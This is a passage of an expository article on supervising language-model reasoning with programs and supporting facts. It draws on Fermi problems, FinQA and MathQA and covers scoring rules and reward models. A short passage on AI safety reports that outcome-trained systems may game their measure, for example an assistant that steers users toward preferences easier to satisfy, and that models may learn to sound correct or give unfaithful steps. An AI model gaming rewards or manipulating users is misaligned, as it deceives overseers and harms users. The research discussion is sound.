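# Programs and supporting facts as supervision for the reasoning steps of language models

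## Final answers, intermediate steps and the two kinds of annotation

Answer-only supervision, also called outcome supervision, means training or scoring a language model on its final answers alone. Step supervision, or process supervision, also uses the intermediate steps that lead to those answers. It needs steps that somebody can check, and two kinds of annotation supply them. A program is a solution written in a formal language as a sequence of operations that a computer can run to get the answer. Supporting facts are the sentences, table rows or quantities that the answer depends on.

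### The school-water question

How many litres of water does a school use each week? Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, put this question into a dataset of Fermi problems, questions that people can answer only by estimating, and gave every question both a program and supporting facts. Here the facts are:

- There are 7 days in a week.
- An average student uses 18 litres of water per day.
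- The school has 516 students.

No fact gives the weekly figure, so the solution splits the question into the number of days in a week and the water the school uses in a day. No fact gives the daily figure either, so the solution splits that question into the water one student uses in a day and the number of students. The solution can be written as the program Mul(7, Mul(18, 516)). The inner multiplication is done first and gives 18 × 516 = 9,288 litres a day, which is then multiplied by 7 to give 65,016 litres a week.

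A question like this is multi-hop, which means that its answer needs two or more facts in combination. Most research on multi-hop questions deals with text rather than arithmetic. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of a question about the rock band Mother Love Bone: which band did its member who died just before the release of the album "Apple" belong to earlier? One Wikipedia paragraph identifies the member as Andrew Wood, and another names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun. The intended route runs through both paragraphs. (The Malfunkshun paragraph also mentions that its singer later joined Mother Love Bone and died, so a good guesser could skip a hop.)

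In the Fermi dataset, a full program contains more than the nested formula. It lists each sub-question, value and fact, and links them with lines such as "Q3 → A2 because F2", which means that the answer to sub-question 3 is the value A2, here 18 litres, and that fact F2 supports it. The language's four operators are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. An executor is the software that runs a program and returns its result or an error. It catches malformed programs and never gets a multiplication wrong, but it can't detect that a number belongs to a different question, because it uses only the operations and values, not the wording of the sub-questions and facts.

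Supporting facts fill that gap by identifying the information an answer depends on. Yang and colleagues asked the crowd workers who wrote their questions to mark the sentences they had used. They point out that earlier datasets of this kind provided the answer but not the facts that led to it. Finding the facts is trivial if the input contains nothing else, so dataset makers usually add distractors, which are irrelevant facts or passages, to test whether the model picks the right ones. Yang and colleagues mix eight distractor paragraphs with the two that contain the supporting facts. In one version of the Fermi task, distractors bring the list up to 20 facts.

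The gold annotation is the answer, program or fact set that a dataset's makers supply as the reference. Kalyan and colleagues warn that their annotators' facts are not always accurate and that each program shows one possible way to a solution. In the school question, for example, the gold annotation uses 7 days a week, but most schools open five. A solver who used 5 would get 46,440 litres, arguably the better estimate, but both the answer and the facts would count as wrong under a strict comparison with the gold annotation.

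### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the input also contains an invented distractor: an average household uses 882 litres of water a day. A model could use the household's figure instead of the student's, divide by the 7 days instead of multiplying, or make both mistakes. In the table, the program check compares only the operations with those of the gold program, and the fact check covers the choice of numbers.

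| Solution | Program | Result (litres) | Answer check | Program check | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Mul(7, Mul(18, 516)) | 65,016 | right | operations match | all three match |
| Wrong fact | Mul(7, Mul(882, 516)) | 3,185,784 | wrong | operations match | household figure in place of student figure |
| Wrong operation | Div(Mul(18, 516), 7) | 1,327 | wrong | division in place of multiplication | all three match |
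| Both errors | Div(Mul(882, 516), 7) | 65,016 | right | division in place of multiplication | household figure in place of student figure |

All four programs run, so the executor reports no errors. The answer check rejects the two solutions with a single error but doesn't show where the error is. The fact check locates only the wrong fact, and the program check locates only the wrong operation.

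In the last row, the household figure makes the result 49 times too large, and the division makes it 49 times too small. The errors cancel, so the answer is exactly right and an answer check would not detect either one.

### Training on answers and training on steps

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ and a question q:

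log p(a | q) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a question and adjust its weights to raise the log-probability of a target text. With plain question-answer pairs the target is the answer, and training maximises log p(a | q). If the dataset also supplies an annotated solution z, the target becomes the solution followed by the answer:

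log p(z, a | q) = log p(z | q) + log p(a | q, z)

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of supervised fine-tuning by their target, which is either the final answer or the full reasoning trace. The input is the same problem in both. The term log p(z | q) trains the model to write the annotated steps z for a problem q, and log p(a | q, z) trains it to get the answer a from them. When the steps are a program, the second term can be dropped because the executor computes the answer.

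A model may also write steps that nobody supervises. The probability of its answer is then a sum over all the solutions that could lead to that answer, p(a | q) = Σ p(z, a | q), where z ranges over both sound and unsound solutions. The sum does not favour the gold program over the one with two errors. Training a model to imitate a gold solution has a different drawback. Because probabilities add up to one, making one wording more likely makes the alternatives less likely, including those that are just as correct as the annotated program, such as Mul(Mul(7, 18), 516).

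Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes a solution, a scoring rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward solutions more likely. A reward is *verifiable* if a program can compute it, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one. This approach is appealing, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), because for many tasks it is hard to demonstrate the right path but easy to check the result. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives formulas for two kinds of reward. An outcome reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where each r_t scores one intermediate step.

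The difference matters because the simplest training method applies the same reward to every token of a solution. It pushes each token's probability up or down in proportion to R − b, where R is the reward for the whole solution and b is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same question. If the model's four attempts are the four rows of the table, the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. Training then pushes the gold solution and the solution with two errors up by the same amount, including the tokens "882" and "Div", and pushes the two nearly correct solutions down.

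If each correct step earns one point instead, counting three fact look-ups and two operations, the rewards are 5, 4, 4 and 3, with an average of 4. The gold solution goes up by 1, the one with two errors goes down by 1, and the other two don't change. A finer method can apply each step's score to that step alone, which helps with credit assignment, or working out which part of a long solution earned the result.

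Counting points this way requires a gold program. Where there is none, developers can use a process reward model, a model that they train to score the intermediate steps of another model's solution. In the common form that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe, it reads the problem x and the steps so far, s₁ to s_t, and returns

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁ … s_t))

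where f is the model's raw score and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training moves r_t towards 1 for steps with a "correct" label and towards 0 for the others. The labels come from people, from automatic procedures such as running code or formal verification, or from a mixture. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right.

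Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model on the labels only up to the first mistake. They score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a single low probability makes the score low. For example, four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.05 give a score below 0.05. Developers use such scores to choose among candidate solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

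What counts as a mistake depends partly on convention. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first *major* mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach a correct solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) is stricter and counts any false statement as an error, even if the requested result does not depend on it. Human readers can also object to parts of a solution that a program would not represent. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a man named Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. An executor would accept the solution's arithmetic, 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, which gives the right answer for two days, but the solution also says that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day".

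The drawback of that flexibility is that a process reward model only estimates correctness. Bista warns that if the reward model favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### What a supervisor can see

Where a reference exists, checking a model's final answers against it is a decent way to catch wrong ones. Reasoning errors behind right answers are harder to filter out, so Uesato and colleagues count them separately. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports such errors behind half or more of the correct answers from three small models. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model can also reach a right answer without reasoning, through memorised text or surface associations, and that an evaluator cannot tell from accuracy alone which of these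 happened.

A program that reaches the right answer by luck tends to fail on new inputs, but whether it does depends on the inputs. For a school of 300 students, the program with two errors still returns the correct 37,800 litres, because it uses the number of students in the same way as the gold program. A test set that varied only the size of the school would therefore never expose the errors. For the first school over a 30-day month, however, the gold program gives 278,640 litres, while the faulty one, which now divides by 30, gives 15,170. Checking the steps would have revealed the errors on the original problem.

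The same concern appears more widely in AI safety. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research organisation Ought places machine learning systems on a scale from process-based to outcome-based and favours the process-based end. Its practical reason is that long-range forecasts and policy decisions provide no outcomes to train on in the short term. Its safety reason is that a powerful system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it. Uesato and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an assistant rewarded for overall user satisfaction could steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action by itself, an action gets no extra reward for changing their preferences later.

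Step supervision is not always the right choice, because it requires supervisors who understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where power consumption and area are easy to measure but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. Their rule of thumb is to supervise outcomes when they can be measured reliably and completely, and to supervise the process otherwise.

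A supervisor also learns less from reading the steps if the model did not use them. A model can write a sound derivation but reach its answer another way. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore ask separately whether an outsider can check the steps and whether the answer depends on them. A step is faithful if the model's answer depends on it. Matching a program or a fact list against the gold annotation cannot establish that a step is faithful.

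## Fermi problems: a dataset that annotates both program and facts

The school-water question comes from a dataset that Kalyan and colleagues built to test whether language models can estimate. Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, suit step supervision because their final answers are weak evidence of sound reasoning. Nobody knows exactly how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest, and a careful estimate can be off by a factor of five while a careless one lands close by luck. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check both the calculation and the numbers used in it, and the dataset provides a reference for each.

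### Real and templated questions

The main part, RealFP, holds 928 questions with answers, taken from web pages (including Reddit's forum on estimation), quizzes and Fermi Olympiads. Experts then wrote the supporting facts and a program for each question. Kalyan and colleagues saw the set mainly as a test, so they reserved 558 questions for testing, 185 for training and 185 for validation. A typical program has two sub-questions, but 176 questions need longer chains of up to ten sub-questions.

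Since 185 examples are not much to learn from, they also generated 10,000 simpler questions, SynthFP, from 12 templates. Each template pairs a question containing blanks with a formula, such as "How many x fit in y?" with Div(volume of y, volume of x). Filling the blanks from a database of about 500 objects and their sizes, weights, speeds and other properties produces questions such as how many basketballs fit in a school bus. For about half of the questions, they added a step by expressing one object's size in terms of another's, so a solver who needs the area of Indianapolis must first work it out from the area of Nauru. The template already supplies the program, so this kind of annotation takes very little work, but the 10,000 questions contain only a dozen lines of reasoning.

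### How a program ties numbers to facts

Some lines of a program state a sub-question, a value or a fact. The grammar allows only two other kinds of line, which specify the calculation. One kind resolves a question into an arithmetic operator applied to further questions, as in "Q0 → Mul(Q1, Q2)", and the other resolves it into a value with a reason, as in the school program's "Q3 → A2 because F2".

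Operators take only questions as inputs, not bare numbers. Every number in the calculation therefore has to enter through a "because" link, which shows readers which fact it is supposed to come from. The executor starts at Q0 and works down through the operators until it reaches values. It doesn't use the wording of the facts, so a program runs even if the number in A2 appears nowhere in F2.

### Three tasks of increasing difficulty

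Kalyan and colleagues set three tasks that differ in what the model receives along with the question:

- **Perfect context:** the relevant facts and nothing else. This resembles a school word problem.
- **Distractor context:** a list of 20 facts, most of them irrelevant. The distractors come from similar questions in the dataset, because random ones turned out to make no difference.
- **Full:** no facts at all. The model has to supply its own, as a person would.

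In each task, a model can output a number directly or write a program for the executor to run. The direct answer often differs from the program's result, even when both come from the same model.

### Scoring the answer, the program and the facts

The answer score comes from Science Olympiads, where an estimate in the same order of magnitude (power of ten) as the reference earns full points and each order of magnitude beyond that costs a third. Kalyan and colleagues made the rule continuous. They take the ratio of the model's answer A′ to the gold answer A, both in SI units. Its base-10 logarithm is 1 if the answer is ten times too large and −1 if it is ten times too small. Dropping the sign treats the two misses alike, dividing by three sets the price, and a floor of zero stops wild answers from going negative:

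score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3)

An answer that is twice the gold answer scores 0.90, one that is ten times the gold answer scores 0.67, and one that is off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. The solver who assumed a five-day school week scores 0.95, but would fail a strict comparison with the gold answer.

Each program receives three scores. The validity score is 1 if the executor returns a number and 0 if it returns an error. The result score applies the answer formula to that number, and is 0 if the program doesn't run. The fact score, used in the two tasks that supply facts, compares the facts a program cites with the gold facts using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited facts that are gold) and recall (the share of gold facts that the program cites). For example, if a program used the household's water figure instead of the student's, two of its three cited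 facts would match the three gold facts, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 2/3.

None of the three scores compares the operations with those of the gold program. Kalyan and colleagues left out this comparison because a different program may be just as good. They describe the result score as a noisy estimate of a program's quality.

In one of their examples, the question is how many punctuation marks are in a book. The gold program is Mul(5000, 3), which multiplies 5,000 sentences by three marks each to get 15,000. Their model, working from a list of 20 facts, wrote Div(5000, 0.005), which gives 1,000,000, or 66.7 times the gold answer. The logarithm of 66.7 is 1.824, and subtracting a third of that, 0.608, from 1 gives a score of 0.392 for the answer. The fact score is 1, so the model picked the right facts but made a mistake in the calculation.

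The model divided instead of multiplying, and it also used 0.005 where the gold value is 3. The fact score misses the wrong value because it compares only the labels of the facts. The answer score doesn't separate the two errors either. Correcting only the operation would have given Mul(5000, 0.005) = 25 and lowered the score to 0.07, while correcting only the value would have given Div(5000, 3) = 1,667 and a score of 0.68. A developer who trained the model on this score would therefore reward division until the model had also learned the right value.

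### What T5 could do in 2021

Kalyan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google language model that is now long out of date, on the templated questions, the real ones or both. These are its scores on the real test questions, as they stood in the conference proceedings:

| Facts in the input | Training questions | Direct answer | Programs that run | Result of program | Fact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
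| Relevant only | templated | 0.14 | 27% | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Relevant only | real | 0.18 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Relevant only | both | 0.16 | 76% | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 20, with distractors | templated | 0.06 | 33% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 20, with distractors | real | 0.17 | 89% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 20, with distractors | both | 0.16 | 85% | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| None | templated | 0.12 | 33% | 0.02 | – |
| None | real | 0.11 | 57% | 0.06 | – |
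| None | both | 0.13 | 54% | 0.08 | – |

With perfect facts and training on real questions, T5 scored 0.18 when it answered directly and 0.36 when an executor ran the program it wrote. The second score counts the 29% of programs that failed to run as zeros, and the average for those that ran is about 0.51. Kalyan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the chain of reasoning. But the comparison changes two things, because the model trains on worked steps instead of bare answers and the executor does the arithmetic. They did not report results for a model that writes out the steps and does its own arithmetic, which would have separated the two effects.

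The fact F1 of 0.95 means little in this task, because every fact in the input is relevant and a model that cites them all gets full marks. The much lower result score of 0.36 shows that the remaining errors lie in the operations, the values or the format. The fact score becomes informative when the input includes distractors. It then falls to 0.75, and the result score falls to 0.21, although more programs run. Among programs that run, the average result score drops from about 0.51 to 0.24, so picking out the right facts was evidently a separate difficulty for T5.

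Adding distractors hardly changed the score of T5's direct answers (0.18 without them, 0.17 with them), but this isn't evidence of robustness. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering "1,000" to every question scores 0.22, so T5 did worse than a fixed guess even when given all the relevant facts, and it probably made little use of them.

Without any facts, the order reverses, and the model trained on both sets scored 0.13 when it answered directly and 0.08 when it wrote a program. Nearly half of its programs didn't run, and those that did averaged about 0.15, so most of the gap comes from broken programs. The direct and program scores are again both below that of the fixed guess, while a small regression network that mapped the question's wording to a number reached 0.32.

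The no-facts figures need some caution because Kalyan and colleagues revised them in December 2021, to 0.21 for direct answers and 0.04 by program, with 76% of programs running. The scores for the other two tasks on real questions stayed the same. On the revised figures, broken programs no longer explain the gap. The programs that ran were mostly nonsense, with sub-questions such as "What is the cost of US?".

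One of those programs earned 0.98 even though its plan was senseless. The question was how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment, and the gold program takes 6.7% of the 1,270,000 people in the air worldwide, or 85,090. T5's program took the number of flights in the US, which it gave as 10,000, and multiplied it by 10, citing as a supporting fact that Europe has around 10 stations. The product, 100,000, is very close to the gold answer. On another question, how many jelly beans fill a bucket, T5 had a sensible plan but scored almost nothing. It correctly divided the bucket's volume by the bean's, but it used a bucket volume of 0.005 cubic feet, about the size of a small teacup, and got 10 beans instead of 5,583. The revised paper lists the score for that answer as 0.00, though the formula gives 0.08.

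Training on templated questions prepared T5 poorly for real ones. Given the relevant facts, the trained model scored 1.00 on new templated questions, whether it answered directly or by writing a program, but only 27% of the programs it wrote for real questions ran.

The next table sets the kinds of error against the checks. The answer scores follow from the formula.

| Error | Example | Answer score | Fact F1 | Check that catches it |
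|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program can't be computed | a sub-question with neither a value nor a calculation | 0 | can be 1 | executor |
| Wrong operation, right facts | Div(5000, 3) for the punctuation marks | 0.68 | 1 | answer score |
| Wrong value, right fact | Mul(5000, 0.005) for the punctuation marks | 0.07 | 1 | answer score |
| Distractor in place of a gold fact | the household's water use for the student's | 0.44 | 0.67 | fact F1 and answer score |
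| Wrong fact and wrong operation that cancel | the household's water use, divided by 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 | fact F1 |
| Good plan, bad guesses, no facts supplied | jelly beans in a tiny bucket | 0.08 | none | answer score, which can't tell a bad guess from a bad plan |
| Senseless plan with a lucky result, no facts supplied | people airborne over Europe | 0.98 | none | only a human reader |

### Larger models

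Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse*, repeated the three tasks with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They did not fine-tune GPT-3.5, but gave it up to five solved examples in the prompt for writing programs and none for answering directly. The table adds a column for the average among programs that ran, which assumes that the overall average counted failed programs as zero, as it did in 2021.

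| Facts in the input | Programs that run (five examples) | Result of program | Average if it runs | Direct answer (no examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 70% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 20, with distractors | 56% | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| None | 58% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 when it answered directly and 0.52 when it wrote a program, the opposite of T5's result with the same facts. Rahgouy and colleagues conclude that such models can reach reasonable answers but struggle to explain how they got there. But GPT-3.5 had to learn an unfamiliar notation from five examples, and it got the notation wrong in 30% of cases. When its programs ran, they did at least as well as its direct answers, which suggests that much of the deficit came from the format rather than the reasoning. This isn't conclusive, because the programs that ran may belong to the easier questions,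 and the unequal prompting makes any comparison rough.

In the broken programs, GPT-3.5 repeatedly left sub-questions unanswered, left facts unattached, or put several operations on one line. In one case it listed the original question as a sub-question and then tried to divide by it. Rahgouy and colleagues suggest letting a model build its program over several rounds so that it can identify the parts still missing.

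They also suggest checking units. One of their fine-tuned models, asked how many drops of water fill an Olympic pool, multiplied the volume of the pool by the volume of a drop. The facts are right and the program runs, but multiplying cubic metres by cubic metres does not give a number of drops. A unit check would have caught this error without any gold annotation. It would not help with the punctuation question, where both numbers are counts.

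A model's programs can run more often but give worse results. After training on the real questions, the smallest T5 model in the study wrote programs that ran 95% of the time when it had no facts and 67% of the time when it had perfect facts, but its results scored 0.18 without facts and 0.36 with them. Rahgouy and colleagues attribute the higher share of running programs to shorter solutions, which offer fewer chances for syntax errors.

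Most later work on the dataset has ignored the programs and scored answers alone. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B only the questions, with prompts of varying detail, and recorded average scores between 0.398 and 0.500. GPT-4 scored 0.466 with the simplest prompt, but it had managed only 0.22 for Rahgouy and colleagues, no better than guessing 1,000 every time. Liu and colleagues repeated a question up to ten times if the reply contained no number, which may explain part of the difference. (Both groups describe the score as full marks for any answer in the right order of magnitude. That is the Olympiad rule. Under the formula they used, an answer nine times too large gets 0.68.)

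Liu and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to separate clear, concise "standard" questions from the rest, and all three models did better on the standard ones. The size of the advantage is uncertain because some of the averages are inconsistent. GPT-4's best scores for the two groups, 0.568 and 0.499, should give an overall score of 0.53, but the overall figure is 0.500.

Sentinel's *REALFP* (May 2026), an online re-run, reports an average score of 0.606 for a model identified only as a frontier model and given only the questions. It also warns that some of the gold answers are wrong.

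Relevant facts raised the score of GPT-3.5's direct answers from 0.29 to 0.72, but searching for the question itself to find such facts can make answers worse. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023) describes a method that combines several lines of reasoning, and reports in an appendix that retrieving evidence for the original question dramatically lowered every model's score on the Fermi task. The same step was harmless or helpful on most of the other datasets. This makes sense for questions that no document answers. Useful evidence exists for the sub-questions, so a system has to split the problem before it knows what to search for.

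A single number also doesn't show how sure the model is. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges on Fermi-style questions. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it 65% of the time.

### Errors that thirty attempts have in common

If a model's estimate is unreliable, a cheap remedy would be to ask many times and average. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models and 529 of the test questions, those with a positive, finite answer. They measured each error in orders of magnitude and split it into three parts:

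error = the model's overall bias + its usual deviation on this question + a remainder that differs between attempts

Averaging attempts shrinks only the remainder. Let A be the variance of the usual deviation across questions and B the variance of the remainder. The share of variance that all attempts on a question have in common is A/(A + B), and its median over the 15 models was 0.906. Thirty attempts were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent attempts would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. Letting the models debate brought them into agreement but did not change the shared error.

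A model that misjudges a quantity does so in roughly the same way every time, so agreement among its answers doesn't show that they are right and can't replace gold annotations as supervision. Different models also share much of the error, and all 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried something close to program supervision, in which the models listed their factors and a calculator multiplied them. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They attribute this to bad factors rather than bad arithmetic, since a product of several bad factors can be further off than one bad guess. T5 had shown a similar pattern in 2021, when programs helped if it was given perfect facts and hurt if it was given none. An executor removes arithmetic errors,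 but whether that improves the answer depends on where the numbers came from.

These models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off the models' extended reasoning and usually had them give the answer before their reasons. Frontier and reasoning models may well behave differently. The study also did not test retrieving a reference value for each factor, which would come closest to supplying the facts.

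### When the gold solution is the problem

All of these scores treat the gold annotation as correct, although Kalyan and colleagues concede that the facts depend on what each annotator knew or found online and that the questions lean heavily towards the United States. Another problem is that each question has only one gold program, even when it can be solved in different ways. The Everest question, for example, can be solved by dividing the volume of the mountain by the volume of a truck, or by multiplying the number of trucks needed to empty Mount Rainier by the number of Rainiers that fit into Everest. These solutions share no facts, so if an annotator had chosen the first, a solver who used the second would get a fact score of zero.

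The task design reduces this problem in practice, because facts listed in the input steer the model towards the annotator's solution, and tasks without listed facts have no fact score. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) groups the Fermi questions with those that may have several valid reasoning chains and uses only the answer score. Kalyan and colleagues suggest collecting several reference solutions per question, as makers of image-caption datasets do.

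More reference solutions would not help where the existing one is doubtful. Rahgouy and colleagues reproduce an example question about how many lives a worldwide face-mask rule would save in an average year. The gold program adds 7 million deaths from air pollution and 41,000 from second-hand smoke to get 7,041,000 lives. It runs, and each number has a supporting fact. A model that reproduced it would get full marks on every check, even though the program counts all of those deaths as preventable by masks and leaves out infectious disease.

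Given no facts, GPT-3.5 tried to multiply the world's population by the share who die of respiratory disease and by the reduction in risk from masks. This plan has a term for how well masks work, which the gold program lacks. But GPT-3.5 multiplied by the population twice, and even without that error its estimate would have been 164 million lives saved a year, about three times the 55 million annual deaths that the dataset gives as a fact elsewhere. Its answer deserved its score of zero, although a solver who followed the same plan with good numbers and found that masks save, say, 50,000 lives would score only 0.28.

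The figure of 55 million deaths comes from another odd question, which asks how crowded the Earth would be if everyone who ever lived came back to life. The gold facts include this figure, which is the current number of deaths per year, and the 120,000 years since human life began. Multiplying them gives 6.6 trillion dead, which must be far too many because the population was tiny for most of that time. One distractor gives the Earth's land area as 510,100,000 square units, which is actually the area of the whole surface. The surface area is also a gold fact, so a model that cited the distractor would get practically the same answer but lose marks on the fact score.

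Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for bad gold answers by flagging questions where their models' answers largely agreed with one another but differed from the gold answer by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. This flagged 29 of the 529 questions. The models were right in the four cases where the value could be checked independently, and most of the other flagged questions were ill-posed. Removing all 29 lowered the median error from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude, so bad gold answers don't explain the models' poor results. The audit can't detect smaller errors in the gold answers, or errors that the models share. Liu and colleagues, who did not describe a systematic audit, dropped only two questions for inaccurate gold answers.

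Sentinel's *Questions* (2026), a newer collection, keeps the runnable reference solution but gives many of its values as ranges, with a source for each. One question asks what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's concrete would fill. The reference solution divides the world's cement output (4,000 to 4,200 billion kg) by the cement in a cubic metre of concrete (300 to 400 kg), then by the canyon's volume, and arrives at about 0.3%. One model's answer was six times too small. Comparing the two programs traces the error to the model's volume of concrete, which was nearly seven times too low, while its volume for the canyon was within about 10% of the reference. The model had put world concrete production at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes, a range centred roughly on the reference figure for cement alone.

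## Writing, running and scoring programs

The choice of programming language determines which solutions annotators can express and how much a model has to learn before it can write a program that runs. Early datasets came with their own small languages, while most later work uses Python, which models can already write. The language of the Fermi dataset has only four operators, but it exists nowhere else. GPT-3.5 got the notation wrong in 30% of the programs it wrote for Fermi questions, even with the right facts in the prompt.

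### How people annotate programs

Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, designed a language of 58 operations for exam-style word problems and published about 37,000 problems with programs. One problem asks how long a 110-metre train travelling at 72 km/h takes to cross a 132-metre bridge. Their model solved it with this program:

add(110, 132), multiply(72, const_0.2778), divide(#0, #1), floor(#2)

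#0 is the result of the first operation, #1 is the result of the second, and so on. The program adds the two lengths to get 242 metres, converts the speed to 20 metres a second, divides to get 12.1 seconds and rounds down to 12.

Crowd workers built such programs from menus, picking each operation from a list for the problem's category and its inputs from the numbers in the problem, some standard constants and their own earlier results. The annotation software calculated each result immediately, and accepted a finished program only if the program used numbers from the problem and came very close to the known answer. Amini and colleagues also tried showing workers the answer or a written solution, but the workers then mostly pieced together a program to fit it without reading the problem. Extracting programs automatically from written solutions also worked poorly, with only 61% passing human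 validation. Of 500 crowd-sourced programs that experts checked, 92% were valid.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) describes a Python translation of the whole MathQA dataset that kept only the problems whose program returned the stated answer, which removed 45% of them. One cause may be that Amini and colleagues copied programs to near-identical problems with different numbers. They note that the source collection did not always update its solutions for such variants. Running the programs exposed the mismatches with little effort, but a list of supporting facts cannot be checked this way because a computer cannot execute it.

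### FinQA: programs for company accounts

In *FINQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) annotated both programs and supporting facts for questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. They hired eleven finance professionals through a freelancing site, because ordinary crowd workers often couldn't do the task. For each report page, a professional wrote a question and a program of up to five steps that answers it, then marked every sentence and table row containing the necessary information. The professionals earned about $2 per question, or $35 an hour on average. They produced 8,281 questions in eight weeks, so their fees would total roughly $16,600.

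The language has ten operations. Add, subtract, multiply, divide, exp (for powers) and greater (for comparisons) take numbers from the report, constants or earlier results. The other four return the sum, average, maximum or minimum of a table row. Nearly half of all operations are divisions, since financial analysis relies on ratios. Most programs (59%) have a single step.

A longer example calculates how the number of Garmin shares that vested changed from 2005 to 2006. The report's text gives the total value of the vested shares in each year (8,249 and 9,413), and a table gives an average value per option (9.48 and 20.01). The program divides the total by the average for each year and subtracts the 2005 result from the 2006 result, 470.4 − 870.1, to get a fall of 399.7. The annotator has marked the one sentence and one table row that a reader needs to check the calculation.

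### Execution accuracy and program accuracy

*Execution accuracy* is the share of programs whose result equals the gold answer. Chen and colleagues considered this too weak for finance, where users need to see how an analyst reached a figure, so they added *program accuracy*, the share of programs that are mathematically equivalent to the gold program. To test for equivalence, they replace the numbers in both programs with symbols and compare the resulting expressions. Their example is this pair:

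- add(a₁, a₂), add(a₃, a₄), subtract(#0, #1)
- add(a₄, a₃), add(a₁, a₂), subtract(#1, #0)

The upper program computes a₁ + a₂ as #0 and a₃ + a₄ as #1, then subtracts #1 from #0. The lower one computes the sums in the opposite order, so it subtracts #0 from #1. Both equal (a₁ + a₂) − (a₃ + a₄) and count as the same program, although a word-for-word comparison would treat them as different. Comparing symbols rather than numbers also prevents false matches. If both inputs are 2, adding and multiplying them give the same number, but a₁ + a₂ and a₁ × a₂ are different expressions.

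Execution accuracy overstates a model's ability because it counts spurious programs as correct. These programs return the right answer by a calculation that doesn't answer the question. Program accuracy understates the model's ability because a question can have several correct programs that are not equivalent. For instance, a program can take a company's total assets from the "total" row or add up current and non-current assets. Both methods are correct, but they use different numbers and therefore different symbols.

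The gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy doesn't measure how many answers were right by luck. Two more finance professionals, who answered 200 of the questions, averaged 91.16% execution accuracy and 87.49% program accuracy. Experts seldom get the right figure by luck, so most of this 3.67-point gap probably comes from valid alternative programs. The best model's gap was smaller, at 2.4 points.

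Both measures also depend on the gold program. In one FinQA question, the solver must find the net change in a water company's uncertain tax positions in 2014. The table lists an increase of 53,818 and a decrease of 36,528, for a net change of 17,290, which matches the difference between the opening and closing balances. The gold program also adds 157 for interest and penalties, but 157 is the amount outstanding at the end of the year, down from 242, rather than the change during the year. A solver who answers 17,290 is arguably right but fails both measures.

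Whether that solver fails depends on the scoring tolerance. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) accepts any result within 1% of the gold answer, so it would accept 17,290, which is 0.9% below the gold answer of 17,447. Execution accuracies from papers with different tolerances are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Finding the facts, then writing the program

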